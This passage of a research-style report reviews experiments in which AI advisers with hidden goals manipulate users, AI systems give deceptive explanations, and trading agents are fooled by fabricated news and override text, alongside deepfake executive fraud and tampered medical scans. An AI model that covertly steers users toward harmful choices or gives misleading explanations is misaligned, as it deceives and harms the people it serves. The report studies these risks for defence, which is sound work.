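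For purchases, people shifted to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the manipulative adviser, 59.6% with the version that had the strategies, and 28.3% with the neutral adviser. (The abstract gives 35.8% for the neutral adviser, but the possible outcomes add up to 100% only with 28.3%.) For emotional problems, the figures were 42.3%, 41.5% and 12.8%. Cohen's *h*, which measures the gap between two percentages, was between 0.64 and 0.68 for the comparisons with the neutral adviser; by convention, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The totals include people who moved from one harmful option to another.

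The list of strategies made no detectable difference to these rates. Someone who wants to corrupt an adviser may therefore need no knowledge of psychology, only the ability to add a hidden goal to its instructions. In the purchase scenarios, the adviser given the list rarely made up evidence (3.9% of its replies). It far more often associated the harmful option with pleasant feelings (29.8%) or drew attention away from drawbacks (23.1%), so a fact-checker looking for false statements would have missed most of the manipulation.

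Few participants seem to have noticed the manipulation. In comments on the purchase scenarios, 5 of the 38 people with the manipulative adviser and 11 of the 38 with the strategy version mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. Sabour and colleagues did not ask about this directly, so others may have had suspicions they didn't mention. But most people in both groups called the adviser helpful.

### Misleading explanations

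An explanation given with an automated recommendation is supposed to help the person in control judge that recommendation. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the explanation misleads in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*. They asked 1,192 people in the United States to rate 20 news headlines or trivia statements each, from "definitely false" to "definitely true". An AI system then labelled each statement true or false, and gave about half the participants a reason as well. The system was wrong about half the time. Participants could then revise their ratings, and the study collected 23,840 observations in total.

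Misleading explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest explanations did, and more than wrong verdicts given without a reason. They made false headlines more believable and true ones less so. Neither doing well on a test of reflective thinking nor distrusting AI reliably protected people, but participants gave less credence to explanations that did not logically support the conclusion.

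The researchers generated the explanations with GPT-3, a model from 2020, and kept only the better ones. Newer models would probably write more convincing ones without that selection. The paper also mislabels one sample item. It lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true and treats an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are bright orange. If many of the trivia items had the same fault, some "deceptive" explanations persuaded people because they were correct. That would not explain the results on headlines.

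The finding about logic offers limited reassurance to someone approving payments. "The supplier confirmed the new account by telephone" is a logical reason to pay, but it is worthless if no such call took place. Requiring a system to explain itself can even help an attacker who can influence the explanation.

### The largest study

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. This appears to be the largest study of harmful manipulation published in 2026. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) covers more people (8,412 in one experiment and 10,317 in another) but concerns political persuasion in general.

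Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine experiments covering public policy, finance and health. In the finance experiments, participants divided an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between two fictional funds, one safe and one risky. About a third then read cards that favoured one fund. The others talked to an AI model for at least five turns while it argued for one fund. For half of these people, the researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear and false urgency. For the other half, they gave it the same covert goal but told it not to deceive or invent facts. Participants then divided the money again and decided whether to stake a small bonus on their choice.

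The table compares the model, when instructed to manipulate, with the cards. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Subject | Strengthened an existing view | Switched to the opposite view | Agreed to act, e.g. sign a petition or see an adviser | Gave up or staked bonus money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) |
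| Finance | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) |
| Health | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) |

Odds ratios can make effects look bigger than they are, but the difference in percentages is also large. Among people who initially preferred the other fund, 65% switched after talking to the manipulative model, compared with 35% after reading the cards. The effect on the bonus was smaller, with 62% staking some of it compared with 52%. Participants staked it on whichever split they had chosen, so this measures how confident they were in their decision, not whether they obeyed the model.

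It is less clear how much of the effect came from manipulation. In the policy conversations, the model used a manipulative technique in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when given only a covert goal, yet the two versions were about equally effective. In finance, the model with only a covert goal achieved an odds ratio of 3.05 for switching, not far below the 3.44 for the model instructed to manipulate. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of mind. Since the control group read cards and did not talk to an honest adviser, much of the effect may come from conversation itself. The model also argued for the safe fund in some conversations, and switching to that fund need not have harmed anyone.

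Sabour and colleagues isolate the effect of the hidden goal better because they compare an adviser that has one with a neutral adviser, though their participants made hypothetical choices. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, the manipulative model had little effect on health decisions, and participants in India usually responded differently from those in Britain and the United States. A developer who tested a model only on British investors could not safely assume it would affect Indian patients the same way.

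### From volunteers to trained operators

All three experiments measure how far ordinary people change a rating or a small choice after a single session. Most participants were online volunteers who judged unfamiliar products or statements and had little or nothing to lose. A finance clerk knows the regular suppliers, may have to answer for a bad payment, and can check what they are told. Akbulut and colleagues stopped participants in the policy experiments from leaving the browser window, to keep them from discovering that the charities were invented. That was reasonable for an experiment, but it prevented participants from checking, which is the defence an operator most needs.

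People may also be harder to persuade when real money is involved. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another person, and some had no discussion. Neither kind of advice changed how people split the money. The researchers promised all 572 participants, including the human advisers, that there was no deception, so the study provides little evidence about manipulation. People may also have firmer views about charity than about which fund to buy.

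Other differences make operators more vulnerable than volunteers. A clerk may approve hundreds of payments a day with a tool that has been right for years, which encourages automation bias. The money also belongs to the company rather than the clerk. An attacker can study one clerk for weeks, whereas the experimenters used the same scenarios for everyone. A flattering assistant can also influence a finance director for far longer than the hour or so that Sabour's participants spent on the experiment.

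A hidden goal in an advisory tool could therefore probably steer some trained operators without their noticing, but the percentages from these experiments are not estimates of how many. A better estimate would come from testing clerks or radiologists at their own screens, with their usual checks available and a tool that the experimenters had secretly biased in a few harmless test cases.

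## Deepfakes that impersonate the people who give instructions

Someone who can pass for a clerk's boss only has to ask for a bad payment, whereas a biased adviser has to persuade the clerk to make it. Finance staff are supposed to act on instructions from executives, and until a few years ago a familiar voice on the phone or face on a screen was good evidence of who was giving them. Criminals can now fake both. The employee they fool is honest and authorised to use the payment system, so the system is unlikely to block the payment.

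### From pretext to payment

The fraud usually starts with a message to someone in the accounts department. It appears to come from the chief executive and asks for help with a confidential transaction. The story has to explain things that would otherwise look odd, such as why a very senior person is writing to a junior one about a payee the company has never paid before. A secret takeover would work, because companies do keep takeovers secret and pay unfamiliar lawyers and sellers to complete them.

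Secrecy also isolates the employee. A colleague may know that the chief executive is on a plane, or may have received the same message last week, but an employee who has promised to tell no one will not find out. Urgency also limits checks, because an employee told to pay within an hour has little time for them. It may matter less than secrecy, though, because a fraudster who wants several payments needs the employee to stay convinced for days.

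A careful employee may doubt an email, so the criminals then arrange a phone or video call in which the chief executive appears to confirm the request. They may also tell the employee to contact an outside lawyer who is supposedly handling the deal. One of the criminals answers the phone as the lawyer, but the employee feels they have checked the story because a second person backed it up. An independent check has to use a channel that the sender of the request does not control, such as a number already on file.

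The employee then logs in, enters the account and the amount, and approves the payment. The software checks whether this user may send this much money and whether the company's account has enough to cover it. If it also flags the new payee as suspicious, the employee can clear the alert, believing there is an innocent explanation. The bank has little reason to intervene either. In ABN AMRO's *The Bank as Your Safe*, Kathelijne Swaak, a fraud expert at the Dutch bank, says the bank must execute a payment once a customer authorises it, and that nobody can easily reverse it.

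None of this requires breaking into a computer. What has gone wrong is the employee's belief about who is speaking.

### The Arup case

The best-known example was in Hong Kong in January 2024. A finance employee at Arup, a London-based design and engineering firm, received a message, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain, about a secret transaction, according to the police account in the South China Morning Post. Fortune (2024) reported that he was suspicious at first. He then joined a video conference with people he thought were the chief financial officer and other company representatives, and received instructions to send money.

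Over about a week he made 15 transfers, totalling HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million), to five bank accounts. He discovered the fraud when he checked with the head office in Britain. All 15 transfers had gone through by the time the police received a report on 29 January, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024). The police did not name the company, and Arup identified itself only in May. A spokesperson told Fortune that the criminals had used fake voices and images, but that none of the firm's internal systems had been compromised.

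That last statement fairly describes the attack, though it may sound like public relations. The employee controlled the transfers, but not voluntarily, because the criminals had tricked him into believing that he was making them for Arup.

The police had never before encountered a fake video conference in such a scheme. *Deepfake video conference sees criminals escape with HK$200 million*, by Gangcuangco, quotes police officer Baron Chan Shun-ching describing it as a "multi-person" call. The number of people probably helped the criminals, because someone who doubts one caller can look to the others for a reaction, and here the others seemed to find nothing strange. Many companies require a second person to confirm a large payment, and the call imitated that safeguard.

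It is tempting to call the employee careless for dropping his suspicions. Yet his reasoning may have been sound, as Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, can show. Suppose the message left him thinking that fraud and a genuine request were equally likely, and that the real chief financial officer would certainly appear on a call. If only one fraudster in 1,000 could fake such a call, seeing the officer on screen should reduce the probability of fraud from 50% to about 0.1%. If half of all fraudsters could fake one, it should fall only to a third:

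P(fraud | call) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/3

For most of the history of video calls, the chance that a caller was being impersonated was probably less than one in 1,000. An employee who still relied on that estimate in 2024 would have reasoned correctly from an outdated view of what criminals could do.

A single convincing call does not easily explain why the fraud lasted a week. The employee could have reconsidered before each of the 15 transfers. But each payment also gave him a reason to keep believing, since doubting the eighth would have meant admitting that the first seven were probably serious mistakes. Asking head office exposed the fraud, which suggests that asking on the first day would have stopped it.

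### The New York indictment

On 5 November 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan announced charges over a similar but much larger fraud. They accuse three people of taking about $129 million from companies by impersonating executives and lawyers. Prosecutors have yet to prove these allegations in court. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), police arrested two of the defendants in Spain and one in Britain between June and September, and extradition requests are pending. "Super intelligence" is the department's term for the technology, which news reports describe as AI that imitates voices and faces.

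ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) describes a group that prosecutors say targeted thousands of companies. An employee, often in accounting, would get an email that seemed to come from the chief executive and asked for help with a confidential transaction. The defendants allegedly used AI to mimic the chief executive's voice, and sometimes face, on a phone or video call, then referred the employee to a supposed lawyer at a major firm, played by one of the defendants, who told the employee where to wire the money.

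*Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that one defendant allegedly kept a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call", designed to persuade victims not to discuss the matter with fellow employees. A lawyer suits this purpose because lawyers ask for confidentiality all the time, whereas a chief executive who tells an accountant to keep quiet may seem to be hiding something. The employee has also probably never heard this lawyer speak, so the voice does not have to resemble anyone's. The call may therefore have been both the most convincing part of the fraud and the part that needed the least technology.

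The indictment covers July 2024 to February 2026. ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) lists the sums allegedly taken from six of the victims:

| Alleged victim | Sum |
|---|---|
| Financial technology company, United Kingdom | $11,578,474 |
| Pet food company, Florida | $5,242,747 |
| Hospital system, Missouri | $4,829,580 |
| Mutual fund company, Massachusetts | $4,639,918 |
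| Hospital system, California | $2,968,497 |
| Bank, Rhode Island | $2,684,580 |

Three of the six are financial businesses, whose staff presumably knew more than most people about payment fraud. Together the six lost about $31.9 million, a quarter of the alleged total.

The six sums average $5.3 million, so about 24 thefts of that size would account for the whole $129 million. If the group approached 2,000 or more companies, this rough estimate implies that at most about 1% of them paid. The true number of victims may well be higher, because prosecutors have reason to list the larger thefts. Even so, most employees who received the message probably never sent any money. The fraud can be very profitable even if it fails nearly every time, and a company whose staff have seen through several such calls can still be deceived by a later one.

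Greig (2026), in *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI*, reports that the money allegedly went to accounts in the United States, Europe, the United Arab Emirates and China before the group converted it into cryptocurrency. Fast, accurate payment software helps the thief, who can use each hour before the employee begins to have doubts to move the money again.

### Showing the fake to a machine

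At Arup, the criminals needed an employee to approve the payments. A criminal can also show a fake directly to software that checks identity, without the impersonated person taking part.

ABN AMRO asks people who open an account to submit a photo of an identity document and a selfie, and software checks whether the two faces match. A Dutch man got past this check with altered images of his own face and opened 46 accounts in other people's names, according to DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026). Some of the identity documents came from social media, and others came from people who had answered an advert for a flat in Amsterdam and sent a copy at the advertiser's request. The fraud came to light because one application combined a woman's document with a selfie that showed a man.

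The man told the court that he knew nothing about the deepfakes. He said he had photographed himself for a job making AI-generated TikTok videos at home, and that someone else had taken over his computer remotely and generated the images. He was claiming that someone had used him without his knowledge, as really happened to the Arup employee. But investigators had found several of the photographs and documents on his phone, and he had transferred money to some of the accounts. The court in Amsterdam found him guilty in June 2026. According to the security company Brside, he received two and a half years in prison, with six months suspended, and has to compensate ABN AMRO. *2,5 jaar cel voor deepfake-oplichter, maakte bijna 50 bankrekeningen aan* (Van Dijke, 2026) also reported the sentence.

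The people whose documents he used lost control in a different way from the Arup employee. They never operated the bank's system, so nobody could have deceived or frightened them into misusing it. Some had sent their documents to a stranger, but only to rent a flat. The bank's software then accepted someone else's face as proof that they wanted an account. These were new accounts, so the victims did not lose access to their savings. If a criminal used the same method to get into an existing account, its owner could also lose the money in it without doing anything.

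Most reported account takeovers probably do not work this way. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records about 4,700 complaints of account takeover to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, with losses of $359.7 million. The accompanying warning describes criminals who pose as a bank's support staff, a method that usually requires the customer to hand something over.

At Arup the payment software had no fault to correct, but ABN AMRO's identity check gave the wrong answer when shown a fake, and the bank can try to improve it. Training customers better would have helped little, because nobody asked them to approve anything. The bank could ask staff to compare the faces instead, but that would help only if people are good at spotting fakes.

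### How well people detect fakes

People are generally poor at detecting voice clones. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) ran the voice-clone experiment described earlier using the commercial service ElevenLabs, and reported it in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. Listeners took a clone for the real speaker about 80% of the time, which matters most for an employee who knows the chief executive's voice and wants to be sure who is calling. The 60% rate for recognising a voice as AI-generated applies to someone who already wonders whether the voice is artificial. Farid co-founded a company that develops detection technology, a commercial interest that the paper discloses.

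Some accounts overstate the findings. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) concludes from them that "even trained individuals" do barely better than chance, but the experiment tested ordinary listeners, not people trained to recognise clones. The same paper cites an experiment in which three seconds of audio were enough for an "85% voice match", which measures how closely the clone resembled the original, not how many listeners would believe it.

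Earlier research on pictures and video gave similar results. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel et al., 2024) combined 56 papers covering 86,155 participants. Average accuracy was 55.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.9% to 62.1%, so the participants may have done no better than guessing. Accuracy was about 62% for audio, 57% for video and 53% for images, but the intervals were too wide to show that any of these was easier to judge than the others. Training with feedback, help from software and similar measures raised accuracy to about 65%. Many of the fakes came from generators that are now obsolete, so the figures are dated, and current fakes are probably harder to spot.

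Köbis and colleagues found in *Fooled Twice* (2021) that neither raising people's awareness of the problem nor paying them for correct answers improved their detection of deepfake videos. Participants were more likely to mistake fakes for real videos than the reverse, and they overestimated their own ability. A finance director's confidence that they would recognise a fake colleague is therefore probably a poor guide to whether they would.

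Nearly all of this evidence comes from recordings, which makes it a weak guide to what happened at Arup. A live call could make detection easier or harder. Participants in an experiment know that some of the clips are fake and can give them their full attention. An employee on a video call is thinking about the transaction, and may blame a frozen mouth or a flat voice on the connection. But the employee can also interrupt, ask about last week's meeting, or make a joke. A prerecorded fake would fail such a test at once, and one that responds live would at least have to give a plausible answer.

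The experimental figures help explain why fraudsters insist on secrecy, which keeps an employee from asking for a second opinion. If one listener recognises 60% of clones, 40% get through. If two people listen and their mistakes are independent, only 16% of clones fool both (0.4 × 0.4). Real listeners' mistakes are not fully independent, because a very good clone may fool everybody, but a second listener still tends to help.

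They may also explain why people ignore their own doubts. If a clerk takes 1,000 genuine calls from executives for every fake one, and judges both kinds correctly 60% of the time, the clerk will suspect 400 genuine callers and have a 60% chance of suspecting the fake one. Only about one suspicion in 670 will be right. Few people could keep acting on a feeling that is wrong so often, and executives would soon complain if they did. This is an argument for calling back before every unusual payment, however genuine the voice sounds.

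### How much money is lost

The FBI's report for 2025 is the first to give a separate count of complaints that mention AI. The averages below for business email compromise and AI-related complaints are calculated from the FBI's totals.

| Complaints to the FBI in 2025 | Number | Reported losses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 1,008,597 | $20.88 billion | $20,699 |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | about $123,000 |
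| AI-related | 22,364 | $893 million | about $40,000 |

Business email compromise is fraud in which criminals break into or imitate business email accounts to redirect payments, and many cases involve fake executives. The "AI-related" label can apply to any type of crime, so the categories overlap. AI-related complaints account for 4.3% of all reported losses. Most of that money, $632 million, went to investment scams, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. PPC Land puts losses from AI-related business email compromise at only $30.3 million, about 1% of all losses from that crime.

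Going by these numbers, nearly all criminals who impersonate a boss still do it in writing. That is probably true, because a convincing email is cheap to produce and many employees will pay without asking for a call. Taken at face value, the numbers would also mean that deepfakes of executives are a minor problem.

But the FBI's figure of $30.3 million is almost certainly too low. The FBI counts AI only when the person complaining mentions it, and victims who never learn that a voice was cloned will report an ordinary fraud. The bureau acknowledges that its AI figures may be understated. If the $129 million alleged in the New York case left the victims' accounts evenly over the 20 months in the indictment, about $77 million went in 2025, two and a half times the FBI's figure for the whole year. Some victims were outside the United States and may never have complained to the FBI, others may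 have gone to a different authority, and the thefts may have been concentrated in 2024 or 2026. Prosecutors may also be wrong about the total. Still, it would be surprising if the FBI's figure were complete when one group may have taken more than twice as much.

Deepfake fraud may also be overcounted. A company that sent millions to a stranger may prefer to blame a convincing deepfake rather than a badly written email, and complainants do not have to prove that AI was involved. The large sums in the New York case could also be misleading. Even the smallest of the six listed thefts is about 22 times the average loss from business email compromise. Criminals may save cloned voices for the biggest payments, which employees are most likely to question, but prosecutors are also more likely to pursue big thefts.

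Financial losses are a poor measure of lost control. In the ABN AMRO case, prosecutors asked for only €6,240 in compensation for the bank, or about €136 for each account the man opened in somebody else's name.

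## False information that automated systems take in and pass on

Fooling a system that a person relies on can be easier than fooling the person directly, as the criminals did with Arup's employee. Someone puts false content where the system will collect it, and the system acts on it or reports it. Automation bias makes the person more likely to accept the result, as does the fact that the result may look nothing like the false content behind it. A fund manager who would ignore a rumour from an anonymous account may still sell when prices suddenly fall, even if the rumour caused the fall.

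### The hacked Associated Press account

At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Twitter account of the Associated Press, an American news agency, to report that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell about 1% in two minutes, from 14,697 to 14,554, according to Shine's *Computers on autopilot trading rattle Dow Jones*. It had recovered by 1:18, after the agency announced that the report was false. KQED (2013) cites a Reuters estimate that the S&P 500, a broader index, briefly lost $136.5 billion in value.

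Computers already made more than half of all stock trades, but experts disagreed about what they did that afternoon. Joe Saluzzi, a trader and critic of high-speed trading, thought that programs that scan social media might have sold because of the tweet itself. Others thought that traders who read the tweet briefly stopped buying, and that programs that track orders then sold because buyers seemed to be disappearing. If so, the programs never processed the false report, but they greatly amplified the effect of the traders' hesitation.

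The evidence doesn't settle whether programs reacted to the tweet. An executive at Thomson Reuters said that its wording would have triggered even the slowest program, but also that the company's news feed for computers left Twitter out because so much of it was useless. DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* notes that the report never appeared on the Associated Press's own news wire either, so a program would have needed another source of tweets. People certainly saw the report, and shared it about 4,000 times in less than a minute, according to *Opinion Dynamics and Price Formation* (2014).

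The false information was spread deliberately. In *Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed Against Members of Syrian Electronic Army*, a 2016 announcement by the U.S. Department of Justice, prosecutors allege that a member of this hacking group, which supported the Syrian government, took over the account. The announcement does not mention share prices, and *Opinion Dynamics and Price Formation* leaves open whether the hackers meant to move the market. If they only wanted to cause alarm, investors lost money on trades that nobody had intended to cause.

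### The Pentagon explosion that never happened

On 22 May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, probably AI-generated, spread on Twitter. The S&P 500 went from a gain of 0.02% at 10:06 a.m. to a loss of 0.15% three minutes later, according to Punching Up (2023). The Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023) reports that the index was down about 0.3% at its lowest, and that this was possibly the first time an AI-generated image had moved the market.

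The Express Tribune (2023) reported that the index was positive again by 10:11. The local fire department did not post its denial until just before 10:30, according to PolitiFact. Investors had presumably found other reasons by then to doubt the picture, which showed part of a rectangular building, not the five-sided Pentagon.

The effect was small, and the main evidence that the image caused it is timing, since share prices often move by 0.3% without any fake picture. It is also unclear from the reports how much of the selling was automated. People clearly helped to spread the image. The Russian state broadcaster RT repeated the story to more than three million followers before deleting it, the Dumas Clarion reported, and an account that looked like a Bloomberg news feed also repeated it. Fortune (2023) found that nobody knew who had made the image or why. The earliest tweet that the news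 agency AFP could find came from an account that promotes QAnon, an American conspiracy theory, according to The New Arab. Whoever made the image may have wanted to move the market, but it could equally have been a hoax for its own sake.

### The tariff pause

The false headline of 7 April 2025 had a far larger effect. American share prices had been falling because of President Trump's new tariffs, and investors badly wanted to hear that he might suspend them. This timeline combines the accounts in Michigan Public's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs led to multitrillion-dollar market* (2025) and Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*.

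| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 8:30 | Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, is asked on television about a 90-day pause and answers that the president will decide. |
| About 10:11 | Hammer Capital, an account on X with about 1,100 followers, posts that Trump is considering a pause for every country except China. |
| About 10:12 | Traders cheer on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange. |
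| About 10:13 | Walter Bloomberg, an account with over 850,000 followers and no connection to Bloomberg News, repeats the claim. |
| About 10:15 | A presenter on the business channel CNBC reads it out and says that staff will try to find its source. |
| By 10:18 | A CNBC employee wrongly believes that colleagues have confirmed the claim, and puts it in a banner on screen. |
| 10:20 | Reuters publishes the claim, citing CNBC. |

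The S&P 500 rose nearly 6% from its level just before the headline, according to The Journal. Fortune (2025) reported that it then lost almost all of that gain when the White House called the story "fake news". The market's value swung by $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18.

That interval starts three minutes before the first known post, so either the recorded times are slightly wrong or the rumour was already going around. The person behind Hammer Capital claimed to be passing on information from "trading desks", which fits the second explanation, but would not say more.

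People made every mistake that these accounts identify. Programs must have placed many of the orders, but nobody has shown that they started the rise. The rising prices did mislead people. CNBC explained that its staff had been "chasing the news of the market moves in real-time" when the banner went out. The rumour pushed up prices, the higher prices made the rumour newsworthy, and the broadcast gave investors another reason to buy. An investor who saw prices rising and then read the claim on both CNBC and Reuters might have thought that several sources supported it, but they all seem to have depended on the same few posts.

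This was probably not disinformation, because there is no good evidence that anyone meant to mislead. Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025) traces the headline to someone misinterpreting Hassett's answer. *Trump official didn't confirm a tariff pause, but markets rallied* (Czopek, 2025) found that X accounts had greatly exaggerated a noncommittal reply. An investor whose program bought at the top had less control over it than they thought, but no one else had gained that control.

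### AI agents that trade on the news

In 2013 programs could scan the news for particular words, but AI agents can now interpret a whole article and place an order. Robinhood, an American broker, began letting customers connect such agents to their accounts in 2026, and Interactive Brokers and Public.com have followed.

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, tested how easily fabricated news could change an agent's decisions. They assumed the attacker could only post in public. Their main agent used GPT-4o mini, a cheap OpenAI model from 2024, to decide whether to buy, sell or hold each of 15 American stocks. They compared its decisions with and without the fabricated news item, about 10,000 decisions in total.

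Fabricated news changed the agent's decision in 62% of trials, while text that tried to override its instructions succeeded in only 14%. The difference makes sense because the agent's task is to respond to news, so it is following its owner's rules even when it sells after reading about an invented scandal. An order to ignore its instructions conflicts with that task.

The agent responded to superficial signs of credibility rather than to evidence. When Wang and Saxena removed those signs but left the false claim unchanged, attacks that had always worked stopped working entirely. A filter based on these signs would be hard to build because genuine news has them too. Larger models did not solve the problem either. GPT-4o still changed its decision in 93% of trials with invented facts, and the newer GPT-5 was no better. Letting several agents debate left the attacks' success rate at 74%, but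 having one agent gather the others' reports before trading cut it to 9%.

These figures assume that the false item reaches the agent, and many real posts would not. The experiment also counted an attack as a success if the agent still bought but changed the number of shares. It measured decisions, not what would happen to prices if thousands of agents made the same one. The risk to an individual owner is clearer. A successful attack led the agent to commit about $16,000 of its $20,000, and an owner who lets it trade alone might learn of the false story only after losing the money.

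### Altered medical images

When false information distorts a price, other investors can correct the price within minutes. But an altered medical scan may have only one radiologist looking at it, so the alteration could go unnoticed until after treatment.

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) trained software to add fake lung cancer to CT scans, which are three-dimensional X-ray images, or to replace real tumours with healthy-looking tissue. Three radiologists then diagnosed 80 patients' scans without knowing that the researchers had altered 60 of them. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of the cases with added cancer and called patients healthy in 94% of the cases with cancer removed.

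The researchers next told the radiologists about the alterations and gave them 20 more scans. The radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the added cancers and 87% of the removed ones. These percentages are imprecise because each radiologist saw only five scans of each kind. They represent about 9 and 13 wrong diagnoses out of 15. The warning also led the radiologists to suspect some genuine scans.

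Mirsky and colleagues also ran the first 80 scans through screening software that had won a $1 million competition in 2017. They state that it misdiagnosed every patient whose scan had been altered, but their detailed results show that it still detected cancer in 4 of the 30 patients whose tumours they had removed from the scans. It accepted all the fake tumours. A radiologist and a program may not catch each other's errors when someone has altered the scan, because both examine the same false evidence. A surgeon who learns that they agree then has even more reason to operate.

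An attacker would need access to the scan before the radiologist opened it. In a security test at a working hospital, Mirsky and colleagues intercepted and altered scans on the internal network, which did not encrypt them.

The software in that earlier experiment needed special training on hundreds of scans, but today anyone can ask a general-purpose AI model for an X-ray. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) appears to be the newest test of whether radiologists notice that such images are fake. Four radiologists judged whether each X-ray was real in a set that mixed 320 real chest X-rays of people with a disease with 1,280 generated by two commercial models.

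The radiologists recognised 45.0% of the AI-made images and correctly accepted 92.4% of the real ones. They recognised 56.1% of the images that a model made from a written description alone, but 34.0% of those it made by adding a disease to a real, normal X-ray. The second method is closer to what Mirsky and colleagues did, and Wang and colleagues warn that people could use it to turn their own healthy X-rays into evidence for an insurance claim.

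The radiologists did better when they saw a fake they had missed beside a real X-ray of the disease. They picked out the fake about four times in five, compared with one in two by guessing. But doctors rarely have a matching image to compare.

Four-fifths of the images in this study were fake, a far higher share than a hospital would see. If one X-ray in 1,000 were fake, radiologists with the same accuracy would wrongly suspect about 170 real images for every fake they found. They would also be less alert than people who knew they were looking for fakes.

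Mickael Tordjman and colleagues tested this last point in a study published in March 2026. They gave 17 radiologists a set of X-rays, some of which ChatGPT had generated, and asked them to rate the technical quality. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) reports that only 41% mentioned AI-generated images when then asked about anything unusual. ReachMD's *Radiologists Miss Deepfake Radiographs in Reader Study* (2026) makes clear that this was 7 of the 17 radiologists. *The Other Side of the Stethoscope* wrongly gives it as 41% of the images. Once the radiologists knew about the fakes, they told them from real images with 75% accuracy, and years of experience made no difference.

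The radiologists also diagnosed the conditions shown in fake and real images with similar accuracy, about 92%, according to JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot*. Their skill did not protect against the fakes, because the patient did not have the fracture or illness shown.

### A false discount and a city's power grid

Some automated systems respond to what people do. Safety equipment on a power grid disconnects lines that carry too much current, and the current depends on when people use electricity. If a false message leads enough people to use electricity at the same time, the equipment may cut off a neighbourhood. Its measurements would be accurate, so the grid's operators would find nothing false in their own data.

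Raman, AlShebli and colleagues (2020), in *How weaponizing disinformation can bring down a city's power grid*, simulated a disinformation attack on Greater London's power grid. In their scenario, an attacker sends residents a false offer of cheap electricity in the evening, when demand is at its peak. Owners of electric cars matter most, because charging uses a lot of power and is easy to reschedule.

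Details of the real grid are not public, so the researchers built a model from maps. They assumed that power lines run alongside roads and that every building is a home. In the main version, a line shuts down if peak demand on it rises more than 10% above normal, and everyone further along the line loses power too.

The result depends heavily on the 10% of spare capacity. If 20% of households have electric cars and 17% of people act on the message, 35.4% of consumers lose power with 10% spare capacity, 5.9% with 15%, and 1.4% with 20%. Investment also adds spare capacity, so a grid upgraded five years ahead of the growth in electric cars would keep more than 80% of residents supplied even if everybody believed the message.

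It is harder to estimate how many people would believe the message. Raman and colleagues asked 5,124 people online how likely they were, on a scale from 0 to 10, to change their electricity use and to forward the offer to friends. People tend to exaggerate in surveys, so the researchers converted the answers into probabilities in several ways. An answer of 5 became 50% in one version and 12.5% in the most cautious. If the attacker reached 30% of residents, between 9.4% and 26.8% of the population would act on the message. With electric cars in 15% of households, this would black out between 5.6% and 100% of residents.

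That range is too wide to use as a forecast. The simulation shows that a heavily loaded grid could fail in this way, but it does not establish that London's would. It also omits any response by the electricity company. Raman and colleagues argue that generating more power would not help, because the lines limit how much can be delivered, but they accept that the authorities could warn people on television if they noticed the message in time. The scenario does not cover homes where software schedules the appliances according to the company's own prices, since a message to the residents would change little there.

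### False traffic reports

In *Traffic networks are vulnerable to disinformation attacks* (Waniek, Raman and colleagues, 2021), the same five researchers then asked whether false reports of accidents or closed roads could disrupt a city's traffic. They surveyed 3,301 people about a text message warning of an accident, and 89% rated their likelihood of taking another route at 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10. They also showed 1,000 people a picture of a road-closure sign, and 97% gave a rating in that range. People have little reason to be suspicious of such messages, because obeying them seems harmless and doesn't involve handing over a password or money.

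Researchers simulated a day of traffic in Chicago, with more than five million journeys and false reports about ten stretches of road. About 1,100 journeys took at least an hour longer when 25% of drivers avoided those roads, and about 29,300 did when 75% avoided them. The larger number was still only about 0.6% of all journeys.

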